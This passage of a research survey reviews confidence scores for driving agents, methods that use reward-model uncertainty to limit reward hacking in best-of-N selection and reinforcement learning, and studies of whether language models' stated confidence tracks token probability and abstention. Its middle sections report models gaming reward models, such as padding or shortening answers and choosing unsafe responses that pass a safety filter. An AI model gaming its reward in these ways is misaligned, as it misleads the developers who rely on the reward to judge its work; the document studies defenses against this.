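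The drop was larger when the nearest obstacle was far away, whereas a hazard detector should react most strongly to nearby obstacles. However, Tetteh and Fleming did not formally test the difference between near and far obstacles, and the estimate for nearby obstacles is imprecise.

The caption tests are more convincing because they use the same images throughout. Rewriting the safe captions to describe the car as not centered and not driving safely hardly changed the result, and the scores for the original and negated captions had a correlation of 0.95 within a drive. Captions such as "the racecar is made of cheese" also gave a drop, though the interval just reaches zero. Similarity to captions describing a bowl of fruit or a violinist rose before contact. The score therefore depends much more on the scene a caption describes than on whether the driving is described as safe. Among the original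 danger captions, those about leaving the track or driving the wrong way showed clear drops, while the two about only a crash or collision did not.

The average similarity to all eight captions, a score that doesn't distinguish safety from danger, also fell before contact. Over nine agents it fell by 0.42, which is 73% of the margin's drop of 0.58. This percentage compares the sizes of the drops in two different scores. It isn't the share of the margin that comes from what the captions have in common, because subtracting one group from the other cancels any shared part exactly.

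The distinction between safe and dangerous captions still contributed something. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight captions into two groups of four, the original division gave the third-largest drop, but the two divisions with larger drops mixed safe and dangerous captions. Very simple image measurements that used no captions also dropped before contact. With only three agents, the researchers could not tell whether the margin worked better than measuring the amount of edge detail in the image.

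One reason for the weak contrast is that this version of CLIP gives the two groups of captions nearly the same vectors. The average cosine similarity was 0.88 both between safe and dangerous captions and between pairs of safe captions. A larger version of CLIP separated the groups better, and the danger score computed with it did rise before contact. Tetteh and Fleming did not repeat the negated-caption or distance tests on the larger model, so the rise may reflect the hazard or some other feature of the scene.

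The result also depended on the camera position. The researchers rendered the same FormulaOne drives from four positions, this time using ten agents. Only the driver's view showed a clear drop in confidence, of 0.45, compared with 0.14 from a camera behind the car and less than 0.1 from two overhead cameras. They predicted the same pattern in two other tasks but didn't find it: three of the four views showed a drop in one task, and only the overhead views did in the other. MetaDrive's overhead view showed no drop.

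The researchers have no rule for predicting which camera will work, so a developer would have to test each combination of task and camera. They tested whether the score works wherever the camera shows the hazards clearly. In the task where only the overhead views worked, the hazards are flat discs on the floor, which are hard to see from the side. The researchers made the discs 30 times taller without changing the agent's movements, and the advantage of the overhead view hardly changed.

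### Training with a constant in place of the confidence

A score that doesn't detect hazards could still make an agent safer. The October paper tested this in MetaDrive's hard setting by training agents with four versions of the reward. One had no CLIP bonus, one used the real confidence, one fixed the confidence at 0.85, and one replayed confidence values from a different drive. The replayed values vary as smoothly as real ones but are unrelated to the current image.

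| Reward | Trained agents | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|
| No CLIP bonus | 10 | 0.281 |
| Bonus with the real confidence | 10 | 0.192 |
| Bonus with a constant confidence | 15 | 0.176 |
| Bonus with confidence from another drive | 15 | 0.210 |

The control agents, whose confidence was constant, had the lowest rate, so the drop from 0.281 to 0.192 is not evidence that the confidence score detects danger.

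The experiment has little statistical power because it compares trained agents, not individual drives. Each agent completed 200 test drives, but more drives can't reduce the differences between training runs. Tetteh and Fleming chose in advance to compare a constant confidence with no bonus, and found a difference of 0.106 (p = 0.036). The smallest true difference the experiment could reliably detect was 0.133. The size of a significant result below that threshold is especially uncertain and tends to overstate the real effect.

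The catastrophe rates with the real and constant confidence differed by 0.016 (p = 0.71), but failing to detect a difference doesn't show that the two methods are equivalent. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the p-value, suggests that the real confidence could lower the catastrophe rate by as much as 7 points compared with the constant, or raise it by as much as 10. A 7-point reduction would be worth having. To show equivalence, the researchers would have to decide beforehand how small a difference is unimportant, then train enough agents for the whole interval to fall within that limit.

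The constant was also close to the real confidence. In the September paper's checks on the hard setting, the median of κ was between 0.90 and 0.98, so replacing κ with a constant changed the reward only slightly. A confidence that varied more might have had a larger effect, either helpful or harmful.

Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the safety gain can arise without visual information from the current frame. The test doesn't fully support this if the bonus had the same form as in September, because the bonus would still have contained each image's similarity to the safe captions. The constant would have replaced only the confidence, κ, that multiplied this similarity. The control shows that the gain didn't require κ, but it can't rule out a contribution from the rest of the CLIP signal. Rewarding an agent with a fixed bonus at every step would settle that question.

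The researchers limit their conclusions to the versions they tested and don't claim that signals from vision-language models are useless. The training comparison covers one driving environment and one learning algorithm, and its test scenarios again overlapped with the training scenarios. The overlap affected all four groups equally, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them, but catastrophe rates could be higher on new roads.

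## Reward-model uncertainty as a defense against reward hacking

A reward model that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about the output it ranks highest. In best-of-N selection, a language model generates N responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so choosing the top score favors overrated responses as well as good ones.

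Suppose quality and scoring error vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the average error is zero. The top-scoring response out of 100 will score about 3.5 points above average, and half of that excess will be error. In this example, sampling more responses still improves quality. But quality can fall if the reward model makes very large errors on a few bad responses, because sampling more responses finds more of them.

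Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, bound the damage when errors have no heavier tails than a normal distribution. If v limits the spread of the errors and b is an offset common to all responses to the prompt, the chosen response's expected overstatement is at most

$$b + \sqrt{2v\ln N}$$

Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises the second term by 73%.

Reinforcement learning performs a similar search by changing the model itself, which is how the models trained with rewards for stated confidence learned to game them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model. But that penalty applies to real improvements as well as exploits.

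### Subtracting the uncertainty

A more selective approach is pessimism, which some offline agents apply to their value estimates. Applied to a reward model, it lowers the reward r of a response y to a prompt x only where that reward is uncertain:

$$r_{\text{pess}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,u(x,y)$$

Here u is the uncertainty and λ is its weight. With λ = 1, a response that scores 7 with an uncertainty of 0.5 gets 6.5, and one that scores 9 with an uncertainty of 3 gets 6, so the first response wins. The second wins if λ is below 0.8.

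Subtracting the same amount from every response's reward would change nothing, so pessimism helps only if the uncertainty estimate u tends to be higher for the responses that the reward model scores too highly.

### Disagreement among reward models

Disagreement among an ensemble of reward models can signal unfamiliar text, much as ensemble disagreement signals unfamiliar states for a robot. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested such ensembles in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on preference data, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On familiar data, the models' accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time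 on two of the three tasks.

The researchers combined five reward models at a time by taking the average of their scores, the median, or the average minus the standard deviation. They first had to put the scores on a common scale, because preference data determine only the differences between scores. If one model scores two answers 5 and 3 and another scores them 12 and 10, the models agree completely, but the first always gives the lower score.

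Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models were less prone to hacking than single models, especially when the members differed in pretraining, but hacking still occurred. Summarizers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. Ensembles did not prevent these problems because their members all made similar errors. The researchers measured quality with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data and so gave the more independent measure.

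Later work supports the same conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model on the combined judgments of several evaluator models. As with a single evaluator, the reward kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K, checked against the correct answers, eventually fell.

Theory explains the limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a convergence rate of 1/√n for an ensemble of n unbiased reward models, so four times as many members should halve the shortfall from the best attainable result. Real members share errors. If each of J judges has error variance σ² and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the error variance of their average is

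$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, five judges have 60% of the error variance of one judge, and a hundred judges still have 50.5%.

### A learned distribution of rewards

A single reward model can also learn to output its own uncertainty. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, give the model two outputs, a mean reward μ and a standard deviation s. Their method, PURM, learns both from ordinary preference pairs by treating each reward as a normal distribution:

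$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(z)\big],\qquad z\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu_1-\mu_2,\ s_1^2+s_2^2\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function. A wide spread pulls this probability toward one half. Training therefore narrows the spread on pairs that the model ranks as people did and widens it on pairs that it gets wrong.

The penalty uses the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other recent responses, rather than using s directly. Overlap ranges from 0 to 1. Two distributions with the same mean and spread have an overlap of 1, but if both have a standard deviation of 1 and their means are 4 apart, the overlap is 0.14. A response with an unusually high mean score will therefore tend to count as more certain. If the high score is itself an error, the response should count as less certain.

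PURM still did well in training. Sun and colleagues used it to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with PPO. Before training, the model won 14.6% of comparisons against GPT-4o, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Reward used in training | Steps before the win rate peaked | Peak win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Five models, average score | 896 | 47.0% |
| Five models, lowest score | 896 | 50.3% |
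| Five models, average minus half the variance | 896 | 47.8% |
| One model with several heads | 832 | 40.7% |
| PURM | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles delayed the decline but hardly raised the peak. PURM delayed it slightly longer and had the highest peak, while using about a fifth as much compute for the reward model as the ensembles. GPT-4o-mini judged quality independently of the reward models, but its judgments were still only a model's preferences. A judge that also favors long or cautious answers would miss some hacking.

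The comparison's settings also favored PURM, because Sun and colleagues tried several penalty weights for PURM but took the ensembles' weight from earlier work. They report one peak per method, without error bars.

### Caution in best-of-N selection

In best-of-N selection, an uncertainty estimate only has to rerank finished responses. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small predictor network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on typical responses. Where the prediction error is large, the response is probably unlike those the predictor learned from. If h is the activation vector and P the prediction, the score becomes

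$$r_{\text{caution}}(x,y) = r(x,y)-\lambda\,\lVert P(x,y)-h(x,y)\rVert^2$$

The predictor needs prompts and sampled responses but no labels. Yu and colleagues trained it on GSM8K and tested it on the same dataset, harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and mixed reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote N responses per question, up to 512, and the researchers checked the chosen response against the correct answer. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

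| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Prediction error alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

This is strong evidence that the method prevents hacking on these tasks, because no model's score determines whether an answer is correct. But on the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best. There the penalty helped mostly by replacing a harmful reward with a preference for typical responses, rather than by correcting a useful reward. Part of the gain may also come from answer format. In one example, the response that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was wrong and didn't follow the required format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

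Larger predictors reproduced the activations better but gave slightly lower accuracy at N = 512, probably because they also reproduced activations well for unfamiliar responses. Changing the predictor's target had a larger effect. When the predictor imitated a random network instead of the reward model, the best accuracy at N = 512 was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution in the same test. Yu and colleagues did not compare caution with an ensemble.

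### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides by uncertainty instead of subtracting it. The method combines the disagreement σ_m among five value estimates with the disagreement σ_h among three simulated human annotators. With Singha's settings, an action with an average value of μ gets the score

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h}$$

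Dividing an action's value by one plus the total disagreement gives a score of 2 to an action worth 8 with a disagreement of 3, and 3.2 to an action worth 4 with a disagreement of 0.25. But division raises negative scores, so an action worth −10 with a disagreement of 4 scores −2 and ranks above an action worth −5 with no disagreement.

The main test was a 10-by-10 grid with a goal worth 10 points and three traps that gave 4 points but harmed the true objective. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard Q-learning agent entered traps 4,289.5 times on average, and Singha's agent entered them 274 times. Three more conservative algorithms did no better than the standard agent.

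This test is much easier than a real one because the annotators' disagreement marked the places to avoid. Singha programmed one annotator to give erratic rewards in the traps and another to rate them as mildly appealing. In a smaller grid, the standard agent entered the trap about 16 times per episode. Discounting rewards by the ensemble's disagreement alone cut this to 4, and also discounting by the annotators' disagreement cut it to about 0.

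Singha evaluated agents on a hidden true reward, which is an independent measure, but the results are hard to interpret. In the smaller grid, the agent's true return was −4.0, compared with −19.8 for the standard agent. An agent would also get −4.0 if it wandered for all 40 steps, with a penalty of 0.1 per step, and never reached the goal or the trap. Yet the observed return of 9.1 suggests that the agent did reach the goal.

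Results from a simulated walking robot are weaker still. The method's return stayed near 110, while other agents reached about 350. Singha interprets the higher returns as exploitation because a separately trained reference walker scored about 110.

### When a safety filter feeds a reward model

Many systems first discard the responses that a safety model rejects, then return the remaining response with the highest reward. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) defines safety hacking as choosing a response that passes the learned safety check but violates the real safety requirement.

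The filter's mistakes can be rare and still decide the outcome. Suppose that 1% of samples are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe response can. The chance that at least one of them appears, and therefore wins, is

$$1-0.99^N$$

which is 63% for 100 samples and 99% for 500. Wachi and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the average errors of both the safety model and the reward model are arbitrarily small, if the search is large enough. A good Brier score on ordinary responses is therefore no guarantee of safety after selection.

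In a simulation, 60% of candidate responses were unsafe and rejected by a filter, 1% were unsafe but passed it, and 39% were safe. The reward model's errors were five times as large on the unsafe responses that passed. With selection by reward-model score, the chance of choosing an unsafe response rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192. Choosing at random among the accepted responses kept it near 2.5%.

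The effect was smaller with real language models. Wachi and colleagues took 714 harmful prompts, sampled 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and filtered them with Llama Guard 3. A separate classifier, HarmBench, judged whether the chosen response was safe. As the number of samples increased from one to 256, the rate of safety hacking rose from 9.1% to 13.4% with a reward model called Beaver but fell to 6.8% with another called Skywork. The candidates and the filter were identical, so the difference came from how the two reward models ranked the responses.

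Wachi and colleagues also tested a form of pessimism that doesn't estimate the uncertainty of each response. It limits how far the selection can move from random choice among the accepted responses. If κ is the unsafe share of accepted responses and C measures how concentrated the selection is (1 for random choice), then

$$\big|P(\text{unsafe})-\kappa\big|\le\sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

With κ = 2% and C = 2, the risk can't exceed 16%, no matter how many samples the system draws. But the method can't detect which accepted responses are unsafe. With Skywork and 256 samples, it chose unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, more often than choosing the response with the highest reward did.

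### Rejecting experience that would make the policy worse

An agent can also screen what it learns from. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, start with an agent that has learned from data without hacking. When a new experience brings a reward that differs from the agent's own prediction, the method takes four steps:

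1. Copy the agent twice and train both copies for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
2. Run both resulting policies from the same starting states.
3. Score them with the agent's current reward model and value function, which stay fixed during the comparison.
4. Keep the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well.

For example, an agent whose task is to push a box upward might discover a button that gives it 5 points but makes it push the box down. Its current evaluator still gives higher scores for upward movement, so the copy that learned to press the button gets a lower score, and the agent discards the experience.

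The method has an error bound. Let Ĵ be the evaluator's estimate of a policy's return, J* the true return, and ε the largest difference between them. If the agent accepts an experience, the policy π₊ trained with it and the policy π₀ trained without it satisfy

$$J^*(\pi_+)\ \ge\ \hat J(\pi_+)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ \hat J(\pi_0)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ J^*(\pi_0)-2\varepsilon$$

Accepting an experience can thus lower the return by at most 2ε in the forecast. By the same reasoning, the agent never rejects an experience that would improve the true return by more than 2ε. The bound applies to a single decision, so small losses could still add up over many decisions.

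Guaranteeing a small ε is difficult because the bound on ε depends on the reward model's largest error in any state, and errors build up over a simulated run. With a discount factor of 0.99 and runs of 100 steps, a worst-case reward error of 0.1 alone adds 6.3 to the bound. Opryshko and colleagues expect the gap to be smaller in practice, because the same evaluator scores both copies and many of its errors cancel.

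They tested the method on four grid games and three simulated robots, with ten training runs each, and measured performance excluding the spurious rewards. Ordinary agents hacked the reward in every task, while the screened agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. However, freezing the initial reward model achieved the same result in five of the seven tasks, so screening was needed in only two.

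Training the robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. Most experiments used the true simulator to compare policies. The method fails if the evaluator already gives the exploit a high value. In one test without initial clean data, the agent did no better than an ordinary one.

### Learned uncertainty and ensembles at similar cost

Only Sun and colleagues' experiment compares a learned uncertainty estimate directly with ensembles under optimization. PURM outperformed the ensembles with much less computation, but one experiment with untuned ensembles can't establish a general advantage. Those ensembles also shared one pretrained model, which Eisenstein and colleagues found less effective than pretraining each member separately. Separate pretraining would probably have made the ensembles stronger but required far more computation.

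A fairer comparison would use ensembles that need little compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several, including reward models that share one network and differ only in their output heads or in small sets of added weights. It cites earlier work in which the added weights resisted hacking better than separate heads did. Sun and colleagues tested a model with several heads, which did poorly, but did not test one with separate sets of added weights.

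Caution takes about as much computation as one more reward-model evaluation per response. Generating hundreds of responses usually takes more computation than scoring them, so a small ensemble might also be practical, but none of these studies tested which of the two methods would choose better answers. Singha's method includes an ensemble and takes two to three times as long to train as a single estimator, so it can't show that learned uncertainty can replace an ensemble.

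A learned uncertainty estimate is a reasonable choice for a developer who can use only one reward model, but the evidence does not show that it detects errors a good ensemble would miss.

### When both are wrong in the same place

If annotators consistently preferred long answers, an ensemble's disagreement would not reveal the bias, because it does not reveal errors that all members share. PURM could learn a small spread for a long, bad answer because the preference would be easy to predict. Caution would not penalize the answer's length either, provided that long answers were common among the responses its predictor learned from.

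Pessimism then barely lowers the bad answer's score. Suppose the bad answer deserves a 4 but scores 9 with an uncertainty of 0.2, while an honest answer scores 7 with an uncertainty of 0.5. With λ = 1, the adjusted scores are 8.8 for the bad answer and 6.5 for the honest one, and raising λ widens the gap. Combining the ensemble with the learned estimate doesn't help when both give the bad answer a low uncertainty.

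Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If five judges all give an answer a 9, it may deserve a 9, or it may deserve a 4 and all five have overrated it. The scores are identical in both cases, so detecting the error requires outside evidence of quality or further assumptions.

Outside evidence also has errors, and if a developer uses only one noisy measure of quality, its noise cannot be distinguished from an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab show that using two measures with independent errors can solve this problem, because only the judges' real errors appear consistently in comparisons with both. They recommend measures that work in different ways, such as a program that checks answers exactly and a judge that was not used in training.

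## Perturbation tests and deployed models: does confidence guide decisions?

A developer who doesn't know the right answers can compare several confidence scores from the same model. If two scores disagree about an answer, at least one is unreliable for that answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are reliable, because both can be wrong in the same way.

### Do stated confidence and token probability agree?

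*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probability in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, each model chose an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. Across individual questions, the average correlation between this rating and the probability of the chosen option was only 0.135, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

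Averages can hide this disagreement. When the researchers averaged each score separately for every combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation between the two averages was 0.48. This was mostly because instruction-tuned models tend to score higher on both than base models do. Among the tuned models alone, the correlation was about zero.

The agreement is weak partly because many models rate nearly every answer between 8 and 10, and ratings that hardly vary can't track anything else. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the average correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.22, and the standard deviation of the 14-billion-parameter base model's ratings fell from 1.23 points to 0.71.

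Zhang and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-14B more closely, using two prompts on each of the eight tasks. Token probability correlated positively with stated confidence in 15 of these 16 settings. Entropy over the options, with its sign reversed, correlated positively in only 5. However, the entropy comparison used a different confidence rating, the average of the model's separate ratings for every option. A model that is certain of one option might give ratings of 10, 0, 0 and 0, which average 2.5, while an unsure model might give every option a 5. The average can therefore rise with uncertainty, which may explain the negative correlations.

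Entropy predicted stated confidence better on trivia questions with free-text answers, where the researchers averaged the ratings of five sampled answers. In ten instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models, lower semantic entropy was associated with higher stated confidence, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.59. On questions about a passage of text, the correlations were at most 0.25.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between token probability and stated confidence in GPT-4o and three open models. They asked for the confidence in a separate prompt after the answer, which may partly explain why the agreement was stronger. In all four models, token probability ranked right answers above wrong ones better than stated confidence did.

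### Changes in wording and changes in evidence

A reliable confidence score should change when the evidence changes but stay nearly the same when only the presentation of a question changes. Zhang and colleagues tested the second requirement by adding short remarks before the task. The table shows averages for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Remark before the task | Average rating, out of 10 | Correlation with token probability |
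|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism of the model | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant text | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to match token probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

Irrelevant remarks, including one about discussing philosophy with a toaster, raised the model's confidence ratings. Criticism raised them too, although being told of earlier mistakes is, if anything, a reason for less confidence. Each increase was less than half a point, but the ratings also agreed less with token probability. Asking the model to match its token probabilities had no significant effect.

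Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, tested both requirements on simulated cases with three possible states whose correct probabilities were known. Dixon added up the probabilities of phrases with the same meaning, as in semantic entropy, then used separate cases to convert the totals into estimates. Dixon therefore tested calibrated phrase probabilities, not stated confidence.

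In 24 cases, each run twice, the estimate stayed within a preset tolerance when the prompt was paraphrased 94% of the time for GPT-4.1-mini and 100% of the time for GPT-4o-mini. Moving the evidence ahead of the definitions of the states reduced these figures to 71% and 81%, though the information was the same. Adding an irrelevant administrative sentence had little effect in a smaller test.

The estimates also responded to real changes in the evidence. Leaving evidence out made them clearly less accurate. When Dixon replaced one observation with a contradictory one, the estimates moved in the right direction in 96% and 100% of runs. Direction is a weak test, though, because a drop from 80% to 75% counts as correct even if the new evidence should lower the probability to 30%.

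### Using distraction to correct confidence

Some answers change more easily than others when a prompt contains a misleading suggestion. Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, use this to adjust confidence in classification tasks:

1. Record the model's original answer and its confidence p.
2. Repeat the question once for each answer that the model did not choose, adding a distractor that suggests that answer. One example is "Wikipedia claims the answer is", followed by the suggested answer.
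3. Compute μ by adding up the model's confidence in each changed answer and dividing by the number of distractors. Compute δ as the gap between p and the average confidence under distraction.
4. Combine the two into a reliability score and use it to scale down p:

$$\lambda_{\text{raw}}=\frac{1-\mu}{\delta+\epsilon},\qquad p_{\text{new}}=p\,\sigma\big(\beta(\lambda-\alpha)\big)$$

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and λ is the raw score rescaled to run from 0 to 10. The method fits α and β to 200 marked examples. Suppose a model starts with a confidence of 0.9. One distractor changes its answer, with a confidence of 0.8 in the new one, and another leaves the answer unchanged, with a confidence of 0.7. Then μ is 0.4, δ is 0.15 and the raw score is 4. If both distractors had left the answer unchanged with a confidence of 0.85, the raw score would be 20. Since σ is always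 below 1, the method can correct overconfidence but not underconfidence.

Starting from token probabilities, CaliDist reduced the average ECE over seven datasets from 26% to between 4% and 5% for Qwen3 8B, and from 15% to about 4% for Llama 3.1 8B. Part of this improvement comes from the marked examples. With the same 200 examples, isotonic regression gave Llama an ECE of 3.3% and 4.3% on two datasets, compared with 2.8% and 2.5% for CaliDist.

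The AUROC results are better evidence that distraction adds information. On four datasets, Qwen3's AUROC rose by 4 to 10 points, which Platt scaling of the original confidence could not have achieved. But the method barely improved the calibration of commercial models' stated confidence. GPT-4o-mini's average ECE was 11.9% before the adjustment and 10.9% to 12.2% after, depending on the type of distractor. Gemini 2.0 Flash also showed almost no change.

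It can be rational for a model to change its answer when told that Wikipedia says otherwise, because the claim is evidence if the model has no way to check it. Suppose there are two possible answers, and such a claim is four times as likely to name the right one as the wrong one. If the claim contradicts the model's answer, a model that was 55% sure should drop to 23% and switch, while a model that was 95% sure should drop to 83% and keep its answer. Switching can therefore show that the model was unsure of its first answer, even when it responds sensibly to the claim.

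*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can change a model's confidence without changing its answer.

### Calibration of models released in 2025

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) reports calibration results for ten models released in 2025. Each model could answer a question and state its confidence, or abstain. Under the scoring rule in the prompt, a right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer incurred a penalty that varied between trials. The table covers Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions, and GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. The figures are averages over all penalty levels.

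| Model | HLE: average confidence | ECE | Brier score | GPQA: average confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
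| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 3n | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

A constant confidence of 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. Every model did worse than that on HLE, while eight of the ten did better on GPQA. Most models stated only slightly lower confidence on HLE than on GPQA, so a low ECE on GPQA is a poor guide to calibration on harder questions. Gemini 3 Flash's average confidence fell by 6 points from GPQA to HLE, while its ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.51. Average confidence fell by about 17 points for each of the two GPT-5 models, but they were still far too confident on HLE.

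These results describe stated confidence under one kind of prompt. The HLE figures come from only 128 questions at each penalty level, and later versions of these models may be calibrated differently.

### Do models abstain when errors cost more?

Wang and colleagues varied the penalty λ for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. By the break-even rule described earlier, a model should answer only when its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. But the models answered nearly all questions at every penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. At penalties of 10 or more on HLE, their decisions matched the rule in only 12% to 62% of cases. Adding an instruction to abstain when not confident enough made almost no difference.

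The researchers then applied the rule themselves, using the models' stated confidence. To make different penalties comparable, they divided each score by 1 + λ. At penalties of 10 or more on HLE, the rule raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, and all ten models improved.

Wang and colleagues take these gains as a sign that the models' confidence contains useful information that isn't reflected in their decisions. But with the rule, all ten models still scored below 0, the score for abstaining on every question. The answers that the rule allowed therefore lost points on average, so the gains came from giving fewer answers. The evidence for useful information is stronger on GPQA, where nine of the ten models had positive scores with the rule over all penalty levels. Comparing this rule with one based only on each model's average accuracy would show how much of that success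 depends on confidence in individual answers.

The rule also assumes that the model aims only to maximize its average score. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) instead estimates how much each model avoids risk by comparing its decisions to accept or decline contracts with its stated chances of success. Avoiding risk can't explain the HLE results, because it would lead to more abstention, not less.

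### Models that do abstain

Kumaran and colleagues found much more abstention. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers, first without and then with an option to abstain. The second prompt advised caution and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. It was more likely to abstain where its token confidence had been low in the first round, and each 0.1 drop in confidence raised the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. However, accuracy rose only from 64% when it had to answer everything to 69% on the questions it chose to answer.

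In another test, the prompt stated a confidence threshold and told the model to abstain and ask a better-informed model for help if its confidence was below that threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it didn't follow the instruction exactly. When its token confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only 46%.

Abstention depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Gemma 3 27B almost never abstained at thresholds below 80% until the researchers tried 20 rewordings and chose the most effective one. They also excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it had abstained on only 4% of questions in the earlier test. The results therefore show that some models can use confidence to decide when to abstain, but do not establish that models usually do so.

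The instructions may explain why these findings differ from Wang and colleagues'. When a prompt states a threshold, the model doesn't have to work one out from a penalty, which supports Kalai and colleagues' preference for scoring rules that state the threshold directly. Models may also ask for help more readily than they decline to answer. But the two studies used different models and questions, so neither explanation is certain.

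Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether confidence causes abstention. They found a direction in Gemma's activations that separated high-confidence from low-confidence cases, then added or subtracted it during inference. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push toward low confidence and 7% with the strongest push toward high confidence. This shows that the direction controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence about confidence in general. They had defined high confidence by how much more probability the model gave to its best answer than to abstaining, so a direction built from that difference should change abstention even if it were unrelated to the chance of being right.

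### Predicting the decision better than the truth

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked eight models to answer questions and state their confidence, without mentioning abstention. Each model then received its answer again and chose whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 tests. For token probability, the average difference was close to zero.

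This gap alone does not show that stated confidence is misleading. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.8 and the other half 0.4, and abstains below 0.5. Its confidence predicts every decision, so the AUROC for decisions is 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.71, because some answers at 0.8 are wrong and some at 0.4 are right.

Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. In the four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than guessing (median 0.49). This suggests that stated confidence partly reflects a model's tendency to commit to an answer, separate from the chance that the answer is right. The test uses token probability as a proxy for the evidence behind an answer, but if the proxy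 had missed useful evidence, the remainder should have predicted correctness.

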